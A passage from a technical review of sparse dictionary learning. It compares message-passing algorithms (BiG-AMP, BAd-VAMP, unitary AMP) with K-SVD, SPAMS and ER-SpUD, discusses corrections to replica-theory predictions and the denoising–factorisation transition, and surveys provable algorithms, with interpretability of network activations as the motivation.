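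These corrections are largest when the estimates are least accurate. In terms of the overlap m_F with the true dictionary, c_F = (1 − m_F)/m_F. In the second round of the run traced earlier, m_F was 0.047, so step 4 would subtract about 20 times the old code estimates. An error of about 5% in the correction would then be as large as those estimates.

This may explain why Krzakala and colleagues succeeded at blind calibration but not at dictionary learning. In blind calibration, c_F starts at η, the noise level of the rough dictionary. This is consistent with their finding that the excess errors grew with η.

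### Tests against other methods

Parker and colleagues compared BiG-AMP with three established methods. K-SVD alternates between finding each sample's codes by greedy search and updating the dictionary. SPAMS processes the samples in small batches. Like an SAE, it uses an L1 penalty, but it finds the codes by solving an optimisation problem. ER-SpUD has recovery guarantees but requires a square dictionary and noiseless data.

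The comparison of K-SVD, SPAMS and BiG-AMP used random dictionaries with 10 to 60 features in as many dimensions, and 1 to 10 features were active in each sample. A dictionary with N features had 5N log N samples, or about 1,230 for N = 60. Each algorithm ran from ten random starting points on each problem. For K-SVD and SPAMS, the run closest to the true dictionary was kept, which is impossible with real data, and K-SVD was also given the number of active features. BiG-AMP selected among its runs without using the true dictionary, and it estimated the sparsity and the noise.

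| Method | Square dictionary, no noise | Square dictionary, noise at 0.01% of signal variance | Twice as many features as dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ER-SpUD | Largest success region | Fails | Does not apply |
| BiG-AMP | Nearly as large | Small error wherever it succeeded without noise | Similar to square case |
| K-SVD | Much smaller | Small error wherever it succeeded without noise | Similar to square case |
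| SPAMS | No sharp boundary between success and failure | Degrades gradually | Similar to square case |

With noise, the relative squared error of a successfully learned dictionary was about 10⁻⁵. BiG-AMP was more than a hundred times faster than ER-SpUD on the larger problems, and within a factor of ten of SPAMS, the fastest method.

The last column is the most relevant to superposition because it has α = 0.5. It shows that message passing can find such a dictionary without a hint. But these experiments do not test the predicted sample thresholds, because they used far more samples than the theory requires. For N = 100, the formula 5N log N gives 23 samples per feature, while the replica equations predict that AMP needs only about 2 at α = 0.5 and ρ = 0.1.

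### Getting started

In practice, a random starting dictionary overlaps slightly with the true one, which is enough for AMP to leave the fixed point at zero overlap. In 100 dimensions, a true feature typically has a correlation of about 0.3 with the closest of 200 random directions. This chance overlap shrinks as the dimension grows, so AMP may need more iterations to leave the fixed point on larger problems, even though it follows the theory more closely on them.

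Parker and colleagues draw the initial dictionary from its prior and set the codes to their prior mean. They set the initial variances to ten times their prior values, so that the data outweigh the prior in the first few rounds. For images, they suggest starting from a standard dictionary such as the discrete cosine transform. They also suggest starting from data vectors that are not too similar to each other. Starting from data vectors is mainly useful for very sparse codes, because a data vector points along the active feature if there is only one, but barely resembles any of them if there are 40.

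If a run ends at a poor solution, the usual remedy is to restart it. BiG-AMP keeps the new result if both the residual and the average number of active codes have decreased. Restarts can help when a small problem had an unlucky start, but they should not help much with a large problem in the predicted hard region, because there the replica equations converge to the same poor solution from every start that has only weak information about the true one.

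### Overshooting and damping

BiG-AMP updates all the codes and dictionary entries at once using the same residual, so their combined changes may overcorrect the same error. The algorithm's correction terms prevent this in the limit of infinitely large random matrices, but only approximately in a finite problem.

Damping replaces each new estimate with a weighted average of the new and old ones. Suppose an update turns an error e into −1.5e, so the error grows by half each round. If the new and old estimates get equal weight, the error becomes 0.5e − 0.75e = −0.25e and shrinks.

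Too much damping slows the algorithm, so Parker and colleagues adjust it as the algorithm runs. They monitor a loss that is lower when the estimates fit the data well and stay close to the priors. If a round does not bring the loss below its highest value in the last few rounds, they repeat that round with stronger damping. After a successful round, they weaken the damping.

Another remedy is to update the unknowns one at a time and recompute the residual after each update. Zdeborová and Krzakala list this remedy for compressed sensing. It avoids simultaneous corrections but gives up the large matrix products that make AMP fast.

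Damping doesn't change the algorithm's fixed points, because averaging a fixed point with itself leaves it unchanged. It can prevent oscillation, but it cannot remove the "middle" solution that causes the hard region. Krzakala and colleagues also damped their updates and still could not learn dictionaries, so damping alone was probably not enough.

### Wrong priors and negative variances

If the assumed distributions are wrong, the calculated variances no longer match the actual errors, and some can even become negative. The reason is a term that appears in the full derivation. Before simplification, the precision (one over the variance) of the reading of code i in sample l is

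(1/V) Σ_μ [ F̂_μi² − v_F (S_μl²/V − 1) ],

summing over the d dimensions. If the model is correct, S² averages V and the last part averages zero. But early in a run v_F is much larger than F̂². At m_F = 0.047, the precision turns negative as soon as the squared residuals in a sample are 5% larger than expected. With 100 dimensions, their average varies by about 14% from sample to sample by chance alone.

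Both algorithms therefore leave out this term. Kabashima and colleagues justify the simplification with the Nishimori identities, which hold only when the student's distributions are correct.

Expectation–maximisation (EM) addresses the mismatch by re-estimating the parameters of the distributions from the current results. For example, it sets the noise variance to the average squared residual plus the remaining uncertainty about FX. Parker and colleagues alternate between running BiG-AMP and updating these parameters, up to 20 times. Kabashima and colleagues note that EM restores the Nishimori identities, and think this is one reason BiG-AMP converges better than a plain implementation.

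EM adjusts the parameters within an assumed family of distributions but cannot correct the choice of family. BiG-AMP users can choose the family to suit the problem, for instance by requiring non-negative codes or giving each feature its own activity rate. Parker and colleagues also point out that extra hidden variables can represent dependence between entries, as when certain features tend to be active together.

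Very low noise makes any mismatch more harmful. If Δ is zero and the variances shrink faster than the actual errors, V becomes far too small, and the denoiser lets interference through as signal. Krzakala and colleagues use the observed average of S², which gives some protection because it grows whenever the fit gets worse. Parker and colleagues instead start the noise variance at about 1% of the data's variance and let EM reduce it, even when the data contain no noise.

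Parker and colleagues succeeded where Krzakala and colleagues failed, and they attribute this to four additions: adaptive damping, better initialisation, EM and restarts. Their dictionary tests used all four together, so it is unclear which mattered most.

### Dictionaries with similar directions

The derivation also assumes that the entries of the dictionary are independent with mean zero. If their mean is not zero, all the columns have a component in the same direction. In the 100 × 200 example, if the mean equals the standard deviation, the dictionary stretches signals along this direction about six times as much as along any other. Every code contributes to this direction, so updating them together produces a large overshoot.

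When the dictionary is known, one can remove its mean before running AMP and account for it separately. Sarkar, Fletcher and colleagues (2018) remark in *Bilinear Recovery using Adaptive Vector-AMP* that it is unclear how to extend this to an unknown dictionary. Subtracting the average data vector, as researchers often do with network activations, doesn't solve the problem because it leaves the columns of F unchanged. It changes the data from FX to F(X − X̄), where X̄ holds the average codes.

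Sarkar and colleagues built their algorithm, BAd-VAMP, on vector AMP, which tolerates a much wider class of known matrices than ordinary AMP does. Vector AMP alternates between denoising the codes separately and solving for all the codes of a sample jointly. The joint step is

x = (γI + FᵀF/Δ)⁻¹ (γr + Fᵀy/Δ),

where r is the result of the denoising step and γ is its precision. Because this step uses the full matrix FᵀF, it accounts for the actual similarities between columns instead of assuming that they are random.

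An earlier method, lifted vector AMP, handled an unknown dictionary by treating every product of a dictionary entry and a code as a separate unknown. This makes the problem linear but enormous. For image patches of 8 × 8 pixels, 64 features and 1,331 samples, there would be about 350 million unknowns instead of 89,000. BAd-VAMP avoids this by treating the dictionary as a set of parameters, which EM updates as

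F̂ = YX̂ᵀ (X̂X̂ᵀ + C)⁻¹.

Here C is the sum of the posterior covariances of the samples' codes. Without C, this is ordinary least-squares regression of the data on the estimated codes.

Sarkar and colleagues tested BAd-VAMP on dictionaries with 64 features in 64 dimensions and 13 active features per sample. They varied the dictionary's condition number, the ratio between the largest and smallest amounts by which a matrix stretches a vector. Up to a condition number of 40, BiG-AMP's error stayed close to that of an estimator that knows the true codes. BAd-VAMP's error stayed close up to 110. On random dictionaries without noise, the two performed about equally well except at very small sizes, and both did much better than K-SVD and SPAMS. In a related problem where all but ten coefficients of a matrix are known, BAd-VAMP was also much less sensitive to a non-zero mean than other AMP algorithms.

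These dictionaries were all square, so the tests do not show whether BAd-VAMP keeps its advantage in superposition. The method also stores no uncertainty for the dictionary, unlike BiG-AMP. This should matter most when samples are scarce, but the comparison used about 21 samples per feature. In separate tests, Sarkar and colleagues found that it was enough for the number of samples to grow as N log N. The replica prediction is growth proportional to N, but log N grows so slowly that such tests can hardly distinguish the two.

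*Bilinear Adaptive Generalized Vector Approximate Message Passing* (2018) adapts BAd-VAMP to data that have passed through a nonlinear function. *Bilinear Generalized Vector Approximate Message Passing* (2020) introduces BiG-VAMP, which also allows nonlinear measurements, and reports better results than existing algorithms on several problems, including dictionary learning.

Unitary AMP is a simpler way to make AMP more robust. It factors a known matrix F as UΛW, where U and W are rotations (or their complex equivalents) and Λ is zero off its diagonal. It then multiplies the data by the inverse of U, which leaves the noise distribution unchanged, and runs AMP on ΛW instead of F. According to *Matrix Factorization Based Blind Bayesian Receiver for Grant-Free Random Access* (2023), earlier work showed that this greatly improves AMP's robustness. *Integrated Near Field Sensing and Communications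 Using Unitary Approximate Message Passing* (2024) extends the method to the case where both matrices are unknown by combining it with variational inference, which approximates the posterior by a simpler distribution. The resulting algorithm, UAMP-MF, covers dictionary learning as a special case, but the paper applies it to wireless communication.

### Message passing on network activations

As of late 2026, no one appears to have published results from running bilinear message passing on a neural network's activations. One obstacle is that these algorithms store an estimate of every code in every sample and update all of them in each round. For the 8 billion samples that Bricken and colleagues used, even their smallest dictionary, with 512 features, would require about 4 trillion codes. An SAE can instead process the samples in batches and discard each batch's codes afterwards.

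A smaller experiment would be feasible, though. With 4,096 features and 20 samples per feature, it would involve about 82,000 samples and 336 million codes, which fit in the memory of a single modern GPU. But a feature active on one token in a million would probably not appear in this sample. Even if the test were restricted to common features, they would still depend on one another, and their number and the distribution of their codes would still be unknown. Parker and colleagues propose estimating the number of features, N, by running the algorithm with more and more features until a penalised measure of fit stops improving, but in their dictionary tests they gave BiG-AMP the true number.

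## Why the replica solution is only approximate, and the attempts to correct it

The derivation of the predicted thresholds for an unknown dictionary leaves out the weak dependence between the entries of FX, which changes the answer at leading order. Some of the physicists who built the theory discovered this error, in 2017 according to Maillard and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the original papers. In a 2018 doctoral thesis, Schmidt confirmed the error on a simpler problem and tried to correct the replica calculation, but did not reach an exact solution. The full explanation followed in 2021.

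### Correlations around a rectangle

Any two dimensions and two samples pick out four entries of FX, at the corners of a rectangle. Any two of these entries are uncorrelated, but the product of all four has a positive average. This is because each feature contributes to all four entries, and each of its two dictionary entries and two codes appears twice in the product, so the signs cancel. If every entry of FX has variance one, the average is 1/N. It would be zero if the entries were independent Gaussians, and Maillard and colleagues used this difference to disprove the assumption.

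In the small example with 200 features, the average for each rectangle is only 0.005, but the data contain about ten billion rectangles. Together they change log Z by an amount of order N², the same order as log Z.

The effect appears in the covariance matrix of the data. If the noiseless data are scaled so that the eigenvalues of this matrix average one, then with d = 100 dimensions and P = 2,000 samples, independent entries would give the eigenvalues a variance of d/P = 0.05. The actual variance is d/P + d/N = 0.55, because the N = 200 random directions cover some parts of the space more densely than others. A student can use this structure, which the older theory leaves out.

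### A test case with an exact answer

Schmidt's simpler problem has one hidden matrix instead of two:

Y = √(λ/d) XXᵀ + Z.

Here X has d rows and N columns, and its entries are independent with mean zero and variance one. Z is symmetric noise of variance one, and λ sets the strength of the signal. If the entries of X are Gaussian, the rotation ambiguity makes X impossible to recover, but a student can still estimate XXᵀ, a task called matrix denoising.

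For Gaussian X, the distribution of XXᵀ does not change under rotation, so the student has no reason to prefer any eigenvectors over those of Y. The best method keeps them and corrects only the eigenvalues. It is called the rotationally invariant estimator (RIE). Each eigenvalue y of Y/√d becomes

[ y − 2 × average of 1/(y − y′) ] / √λ,

where the average runs over the other eigenvalues y′. Noise pushes eigenvalues apart, and the formula undoes this. If Y is pure noise, the average equals y/2 and every eigenvalue shrinks to zero, as it should.

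Random-matrix theory also gives the exact smallest error for this problem. Maillard and colleagues showed that the RIE achieves this error, and confirmed the result on matrices with 3,000 rows. The older theory predicts a larger error because it treats the entries of XXᵀ as independent, so it can only multiply them all by the same factor. Its predicted error is 1/(1 + s) of the signal variance, where s is the ratio of signal variance to noise variance.

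A weak-signal expansion in *Statistical limits of dictionary learning* (Barbier and Macris, 2021) implies that the exact error is about αs² lower than the older theory predicts. The older theory therefore becomes more accurate as superposition increases, because a sum over many features looks more like independent noise. For the rectangular product FX, a similar calculation gives a difference of about απs³, which also shrinks with superposition but grows with the number of samples. Without noise, the older theory predicts that a small amount of information about the dictionary starts to grow when απ reaches one, and by then the neglected term is no longer small.

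### Expanding around independence

Maillard and colleagues looked for the missing terms with a high-temperature expansion, a method that Plefka, Georges and Yedidia developed for magnetic models. The expansion fixes the mean and variance of every unknown and multiplies the interaction between the unknowns and the data by a number η. At η = 0, all the unknowns are independent and the free entropy is easy to compute. The method then expands the free entropy in powers of η and sets η to 1.

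Up to second order, the expansion reproduces the equations of Kabashima and colleagues. For the symmetric model, the third order adds

(1/6N^(3/2)) Σ g_μν g_νκ g_κμ v_μi v_νi v_κi,

where the sum runs over all features i and all triples of different dimensions μ, ν and κ. With Gaussian noise, g is the part of Y that the current estimate leaves unexplained, divided by the noise variance, and v is the remaining uncertainty about an entry of X. If g were independent noise, the products around each triangle would average out. They do not, because g still contains some of the structure of XXᵀ.

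For FX the first correction appears at fourth order and involves rectangles. If all the dictionary entries have the same uncertainty v_F and all the codes have the same uncertainty v_X, the correction is proportional to (v_F v_X)², with a coefficient that depends on the singular values of g. Relative to the prediction error V, the correction is about (v_F v_X / V)². A student who knows nothing has v_F = 1 (with the entries of F scaled to variance one), v_X = ρ and V = Δ + ρ, so at low noise this ratio is close to one and the older theory is unreliable. Near perfect recovery, v_F and v_X are both proportional to V, so the correction vanishes.

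Adding the third-order term brought the predicted error for matrix denoising much closer to the exact error when α was small, but did not remove the gap. Maillard and colleagues conjecture that including every order would give the exact solution. They have no formula for the higher orders, and the algorithms they tried to build from the corrected equations either diverged or returned an estimate of zero.

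### Replacing one overlap by a spectrum

Barbier and Macris went back to the replica method and looked for a weaker assumption. The older calculation describes how similar two copies of X are by a single number. They kept the whole N × N overlap matrix

Q = (Xᵃ)ᵀXᵇ / d,

whose entries compare each feature in copy a with each feature in copy b. For the symmetric model with Gaussian noise, the average over the data depends only on the singular values of these matrices. This step is exact and requires no assumption about the entries of XXᵀ.

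They then assumed spectral replica symmetry, meaning that the singular values for different pairs of copies are independent and follow the same distribution p. This is the distribution for two unrelated matrices drawn from the prior. The problem reduces to maximising

log p(σ) + (λd/2) Σσᵢ²

over the singular values σ. The first term favours values that are typical of unrelated copies, and the second favours copies that resemble each other. The maximum gives the mutual information, and the average singular value gives the overlap with the truth. Barbier and Macris also extended the method to FX.

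The formula has about N unknowns instead of N², but it is still very hard to evaluate. It requires the joint distribution of all the singular values of a product of two random matrices, which is hard to find for most priors. Even for Gaussian matrices, where this distribution is known, the formula contains a second maximisation and an average over all rotations. Barbier and Macris believed the formula to be exact but checked it only in a special case, where X is a multiple of an orthogonal matrix and Y contains no information about X.

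The sum of the singular values can also be high even when the student has not found a single feature, because it measures the overlap after the best possible rotation of the estimate's columns.

### Two phases in the symmetric model

This distinction is central to the 2024 paper by Barbier and colleagues on the phase diagram of matrix denoising. They studied the symmetric model with non-Gaussian entries, mostly +1 or −1 with equal probability. These entries remove the rotational symmetry, so factorisation, which means recovering X up to the order and signs of its columns, becomes possible in principle.

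Semerjian had conjectured that the smallest possible denoising error is universal, meaning that it is the same for every distribution of the entries with mean zero and variance one. The conjecture was based on the fact that each entry of XXᵀ is a sum of many terms, and many properties of large random matrices depend only on the mean and variance of such terms. If the conjecture held, ±1 entries would not make denoising easier, and the RIE would be optimal for them as well.

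Barbier and colleagues tested this by Monte Carlo sampling from the posterior, in problems with 50 to 1,800 unknowns. They ran copies of the samplers at several temperatures and let them exchange states to keep them from getting stuck. With half as many features as dimensions, the error for ±1 entries stayed close to the RIE's while the signal was weak. Above a certain signal strength, it dropped sharply to far below the RIE's, and the drop was steeper in larger problems. A second, asymmetric distribution with two possible values behaved the same way.

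They concluded that there are two phases. In the denoising phase, the error is universal and the RIE is optimal. In the factorisation phase, knowing the true distribution of the entries helps, and a student with unlimited computation can recover X. They expect the change between phases to be a true jump in the limit of large matrices.

Below the transition, in problems with 60 dimensions and 30 features, each column of a sampled X overlapped slightly with many true columns. The apparent recoveries found by matching columns greedily were no better than one would expect from choosing the largest of many small random overlaps. The samples did resemble the truth after the best rotation, so the student had learned X only up to a rotation. Above the transition, each sampled column paired off with one true column.

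### Why universality must fail

The simulations are small, but Barbier and colleagues also proved that universality cannot hold at every signal strength. An entry that is +1 or −1 carries at most log 2 of information, so Y cannot contain more than log 2 of information about each entry of X. With Gaussian entries, the information grows without limit as the signal gets stronger, so the two information curves must separate at some point. The same argument gives an upper bound on the signal strength at which the transition occurs, for any distribution with finitely many values.

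The proof does not cover continuous distributions, a case Barbier and colleagues leave open. Sparse codes with Gaussian active values are partly continuous, but we can compare them with Gaussian codes by counting unknowns. In superposition, Gaussian codes allow FX to be any d × P matrix, so at low noise the information in Y grows like (dP/2) log(1/Δ). With sparse codes, the continuous unknowns are the dN entries of F and about ρNP active values in X, so the information grows no faster than ((dN + ρNP)/2) log(1/Δ). In the small example with 2,000 samples, dP is 200,000 and dN + ρNP is 100,000, so the information grows at most half as fast with sparse codes as with Gaussian codes.

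The second rate is lower exactly when π exceeds π*, the threshold obtained by counting equations. Above π*, sparse codes must therefore stop behaving like Gaussian ones once the noise is low enough. The argument does not determine how low the noise must be, or prove that the student then recovers every feature.

### Where the older equations are right

To predict the error in the factorisation phase, Barbier and colleagues removed one row of X and asked how well the student could estimate it from the rest. This step is exact. They then made one approximation, which was to replace everything the student knows about the other rows by an independent noisy reading of each entry. The removed row is no different from the others, so the quality r of these readings has to be the same for all of them. This gives

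r = λq / (1 + (λ/α)(1 − q²)),

where q is the overlap with the truth that a reading of quality r provides. In the denominator, 1 is the measurement noise and the other term is the part of the signal that the student cannot yet explain.

The older replica approach gives the same equations for this model. Physicists had rejected that approach after comparing it with the exact solution for Gaussian entries. But Gaussian entries have no factorisation phase, so the comparison tested the equations only where they fail. With ±1 entries, the equations closely matched the simulations above the transition, where the error falls exponentially as λ grows. In that phase the student has information about the individual entries of X, which independent readings describe well, but they cannot represent the denoising phase, where the student has information only about combinations of entries.

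For the full phase diagram, Barbier and colleagues calculate the mutual information both from the exact Gaussian formula and from the older equations, and take the smaller value. The transition is where the two curves cross, which is at λ ≈ 9.1 when there are half as many features as dimensions. In simulations with 40 dimensions and 20 features, the transition appeared earlier, at around λ = 7.

They explain the difference by the size of the problem. Since Y cannot reveal the order or signs of the columns, the information per entry is limited to

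log 2 − log(2^N N!)/(dN),

which is 0.623 at this size instead of 0.693. The Gaussian curve reaches 0.623 at λ ≈ 7.2. This is a convincing explanation, but it means that the value of 9.1 rests on theory and not on a direct observation.

The older equations also make a specific mistake below the transition. For small q, they predict that a slight hint about X grows when

λ(1 − N/d) > 1.

With half as many features as dimensions, the predicted overlap therefore becomes positive at λ = 2. Barbier and colleagues found no actual overlap with individual columns until the transition, and they regard the prediction as an artefact. In dictionary learning, π_F and the "middle" solutions are both doubtful for this reason, since π_F comes from the same kind of calculation and the "middle" solutions describe the same kind of partial recovery.

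### The algorithmic barrier

Barbier and colleagues found that ordinary Monte Carlo algorithms do not reach the factorisation phase from a random start. On problems with 40 dimensions and 28 features, a single run did worse than the RIE above λ ≈ 7.5. Averaging 32 runs matched the RIE but did not beat it. Only runs that started from the true X did better. Barbier and colleagues expect this barrier to remain however strong the signal is, so the phase diagram would have no easy region for factorisation.

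Camilli and Mézard had earlier tried to recover the columns of X by decimation, which treats them as patterns stored in an associative memory. It retrieves one pattern, removes its contribution from Y, and repeats on what is left. Barbier and colleagues report that decimation can beat the RIE when the signal is strong, the features are few compared with the dimensions, and the entries are ±1. But the search time grows exponentially with d.

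Decimation also loses useful information by estimating one column at a time. The true columns are nearly perpendicular, so when a student estimates them all together, each estimate keeps the others away from its own column. Without this effect, decimation needs a stronger signal. When N is much smaller than d, little is lost, and decimation is probably optimal apart from its running time.

The symmetric model has no easy region, yet BiG-AMP recovered sparse dictionaries from random starts in experiments. These results may not conflict, because the symmetric model's ±1 entries are not sparse and it provides a single d × d matrix, with no way to add samples, while BiG-AMP had about 20 samples per feature. The barrier in the symmetric model makes a hard region for dictionary learning more plausible, but it doesn't show how many samples are needed to get past it.

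### Work from 2025 and 2026

The infinitesimal hint that the older theory uses to fix the order and signs of the features may need more care. In a 2025 note, Semerjian points out that the usual squared error is a poor measure when many versions of the answer fit the data equally well. A better measure is the distance to the closest equivalent answer, but the best estimate is then usually no longer a posterior mean and is much harder to calculate. A hint is enough to select one version when the number of features is fixed, but with N features the number of versions grows with the size of the problem, and Semerjian thinks researchers may have underestimated the consequences.

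Algorithms that use the whole spectrum are also improving. *Extensive-Rank Matrix Denoising Under i.i.d. Non-Gaussian Noise* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that alternates between a rectangular version of the RIE and a denoiser that acts on each entry separately. The paper applies it to robust PCA, which splits a data matrix into a low-rank part and a sparse part. On 2,000 × 2,000 matrices, the algorithm succeeded over a wider range of ranks and sparsities than BiG-AMP. Its state evolution, which is still a conjecture, closely matched the errors in simulations.

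Under that conjecture, He and colleagues proved a condition under which perfect recovery is a stable solution. In the robust PCA example, this condition amounts to comparing the number of equations with the number of unknowns, as for π*. If the low-rank part has rank 600 and 15% of the sparse part's entries are non-zero, the two parts have about 2.04 million and 0.6 million unknowns. The data provide 4 million equations, which is more than the total number of unknowns, so perfect recovery is stable. But the method estimates the low-rank matrix, not its factors, so it does not recover a dictionary.

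There is still no general theory. *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Attention-Indexed Models* (2026) describes matrix denoising at extensive rank as largely open when the signal is not rotationally invariant.

### What remains of the older phase diagram

The table lists the main predictions for sparse dictionary learning. The numbers are for α = 0.5, with ρ = 0.2 where the prediction depends on it.

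| Older prediction | Current standing | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recovery needs more than π* = 1.67 samples per feature | Holds | It follows from counting equations and unknowns |
| Without noise, π* is enough for an optimal student | Probably right, but unproved | The first neglected term vanishes near the truth, where the free entropy grows without limit |
| With noise Δ = 0.0001, an optimal student needs about 3.1 | Number doubtful | It depends on a competing solution that the theory describes badly |
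| A slight hint starts to grow at π_F = 2 | Doubtful | The corresponding prediction fails in the symmetric model |
| AMP partly recovers the dictionary between π_F and πs | Doubtful | The same failure affects partial recovery |
| AMP succeeds above πs = 3.84 | Location unknown | BiG-AMP succeeds with about 20 samples per feature, but its tests did not locate the threshold |
| A hard region separates π* from πs | Plausible, extent unknown | Monte Carlo runs meet a similar barrier in the symmetric model |
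| AMP fails above ρ = 0.317, however many samples it has | Holds | This limit comes from the theory for a known dictionary, which is exact |
| A good rough copy of the dictionary makes AMP's errors predictable | Approximately right | The first neglected term is small when v_F is small |

Nobody has yet located a denoising–factorisation transition for FX with sparse codes. Barbier and colleagues call the rectangular model the most natural next step and also plan to compare BiG-AMP and similar algorithms with their results. All their reported simulations had fewer features than dimensions, so they did not test superposition. The approximation should improve as features are added at a fixed number of samples per feature, but a large SAE dataset has far more samples than features, and in that case the neglected correlations can still be large.

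## Algorithms with proofs and the number of samples they need

Computer scientists and statisticians have proved theorems about dictionary learning without the replica method. These hold for finite datasets, and many cover dictionaries that are not random, but most give the number of samples needed only up to an unspecified constant factor. They usually assume that the number of features active in a sample, K = ρN, grows more slowly than N, whereas the physics predictions keep ρ fixed.

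### When the data determine the dictionary

Suppose a dictionary and codes reproduce noiseless data exactly, with at most K active features in every sample. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, showed when these must be the true dictionary and codes, up to order and scale. The true dictionary must never map two different K-sparse codes to the same data vector. This holds if every 2K columns are linearly independent, which is true of almost every matrix with d ≥ 2K. The small example, with K = 40 and d = 100, satisfies d ≥ 2K.

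The samples must also cover every possible set of K active features. Samples with the same active set lie in one K-dimensional subspace. If each subspace contains enough of them, the two factorisations must use the same subspaces, by the pigeonhole principle. Intersecting these subspaces gives smaller and smaller ones, until only the lines along the individual features remain. This argument requires at least as many samples as the 10^44 that Aharon and colleagues required for the small example. Hillar and Sommer note that computer experiments succeed with fewer.

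Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, extended the result to noisy data, where the error in the dictionary grows in proportion to the noise. They also showed that the data need not contain every combination of features. It is enough if, for each feature, the active sets containing it have no other feature in common. For example, if 10,000 features are arranged in a 100 × 100 grid, the 200 sets formed by its rows and columns are enough. If the fitted dictionary in this example has ten more columns than the true one, the theorem still guarantees recovery of 9,990 of the true features. But the number of samples required from each set remains combinatorial, and Garfinkle and Hillar describe finding the number actually necessary as a basic open problem.

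A theorem in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) lets the size of the dictionary vary too. The theorem assumes that all combinations of K features occur, with sufficiently varied strengths. Under this assumption, any well-behaved dictionary that reproduces the data exactly with fewer columns must use at least 2K features on some inputs. The assumption requires infinitely many samples when K is at least two, so the theorem gives no sample count.

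For square dictionaries (N = d) with random codes, far fewer samples are enough. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012) proved that about N log N samples determine the dictionary, even if a constant fraction of the features is active. The proof uses the sparsity of the rows of X, each of which lists one feature's codes across all the samples. With high probability, each row has at most (10/9)ρP non-zero entries, while every combination of two or more rows has at least (11/9)ρP. The rows of X are therefore the sparsest combinations of the rows of Y.

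The logarithm is unavoidable when features are very rare, because a feature that is never active does not affect the data. A feature is inactive in all P samples with probability about e^(−ρP), so seeing all N features takes about (log N)/ρ samples, or N log N if ρ = 1/N. This is consistent with the counting bound π*, which contains no logarithm, because the logarithm matters only when fewer than about log N features are active per sample. With N = d = 200 and ρ = 0.2, for example, seeing every feature takes only about 26 samples, while the counting bound requires 250.

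### Linear programs for square dictionaries

Searching directly for the sparsest combination of rows is impractical. ER-SpUD, the algorithm that Spielman and colleagues proposed, uses the L1 norm instead and solves many linear programs of the form

minimise ‖wᵀY‖₁ subject to rᵀw = 1,

where r is one sample or the sum of two. The constraint rules out w = 0. To see what the program does, write r = Fb and z = Fᵀw. The problem becomes

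minimise ‖zᵀX‖₁ subject to bᵀz = 1.

If the codes are sparse enough, the optimal z puts all its weight on the feature that is most active in r. Then wᵀY is that feature's row of X, up to scale. Different choices of r produce different rows, and a final step keeps the sparsest independent ones.

The method works only while K is below roughly √N. Putting all the weight on one feature gives an objective of about ρP. Suppose the weight is instead spread over the K features in r, with about 1/K on each. A typical sample activates ρK of them, and their random signs partly cancel, so the objective is about P√(ρK)/K = P/√N. This is lower than ρP once ρ exceeds 1/√N, which means K > √N. Spielman and colleagues proved that the method fails when K exceeds a multiple of √(N log N).

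Their guarantee required about N² log² N samples, and they conjectured that N log N would be enough. *An improved analysis of the ER-SpUD dictionary learning algorithm* (Błasiok and Nelson, 2016) showed that the original algorithm can need about N^1.99 samples, which contradicted a claim by Luh and Vu that N log⁴ N were enough. The original algorithm pairs the samples at random, giving P/2 pairs, and relies on pairs that share a feature. Two samples share a given feature with probability ρ², so when ρ is about 1/N, it takes about N² pairs to find one that shares it. Trying all P²/2 pairs reduces the requirement to N log N samples. *A note on the sample complexity of the Er-SpUD algorithm* (Adamczak, 2016) proved the same bound for the same change.

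### Descent on the sphere

*Complete Dictionary Recovery over the Sphere I* (Sun, Qu and Wright, 2015) gets past the √N limit by changing the constraint. The method first transforms the data so that the features are nearly perpendicular, then looks for the unit vector q that minimizes the average of a slightly smoothed |qᵀy|. With Gaussian active codes, this average is about 0.8ρ if q points along a feature and about 0.8√ρ if q is spread over many features. Since ρ is smaller than √ρ, spreading q raises the average under this constraint.

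They proved that for ρ below 1/3 and enough samples, every local minimum lies close to a feature, and every saddle point has a direction that leads downhill. An algorithm that uses curvature can therefore find a feature from any starting point. This landscape has no counterpart to the "middle" solution where the replica equations predict AMP stops.

The guarantee requires a number of samples polynomial in N, sometimes of high degree. Błasiok and Nelson estimate that very sparse codes need about N⁹ samples. Adamczak reports that simulations by Sun and colleagues suggested at least N² log N samples are needed, even when the features are exactly perpendicular.

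Neither approach extends directly to superposition, because both look for a vector w whose inner product with every feature except one is zero. When N is greater than d, such a vector generally doesn't exist, so the rows of X can't be formed from the rows of Y.

### Clustering samples that share a feature

*New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries* (Arora, Ge and Moitra, 2013) gave an early algorithm with a guarantee in superposition. The guarantee assumes that any two features, scaled to length one, have an inner product of at most μ/√d, and that active codes average zero and have magnitudes between 1 and a constant.

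1. Take the inner product of every pair of samples. A large value means that the two samples share a feature.
2. Treat the samples as points in a graph, link the pairs that share a feature, and look for clusters. Each cluster contains the samples in which one particular feature is active, and each sample belongs to K clusters.
3. Estimate each feature as the direction in which the samples of its cluster vary most.
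4. Alternate between updating the codes and the dictionary until the estimates are accurate.

The first step limits K. Two samples with no feature in common still have K² small terms in their inner product, which add up to about K/√d when the signs and directions are random. A shared feature adds a term of size one or more, so the test works only if K is well below √d. In the small example, the interference is about 4, which hides the term from a shared feature. For d = 10,000, √d is 100, but the logarithm in the theorem lowers the limit to about 11 active features, ignoring the unknown constants.

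The number of samples needed is N²/K² + NK², up to logarithmic factors. The first term is roughly the number of samples it takes for two given features to appear together once. The sum is smallest when K is about N^(1/4), where it is about N^(3/2). Even then, the number of samples per feature grows like √N.

Agarwal and colleagues independently analysed methods of this kind, including alternating minimisation, which solves for the codes and the dictionary in turn. According to Arora and colleagues, the guarantees from this analysis allow only d^(1/4) or d^(1/6) active features, and alternating minimisation needs a good initial dictionary.

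### Higher moments

The covariance of the data cannot distinguish individual features from a rotated set, but higher moments can. Take a direction u and let sᵢ = uᵀfᵢ. For noiseless data with Gaussian active codes,

average of (uᵀy)⁴ = 3ρ²(Σ sᵢ²)² + 3ρ(1 − ρ) Σ sᵢ⁴.

The first term depends only on the covariance, while the second depends on the individual features and vanishes at ρ = 1, where the dictionary is not identifiable.

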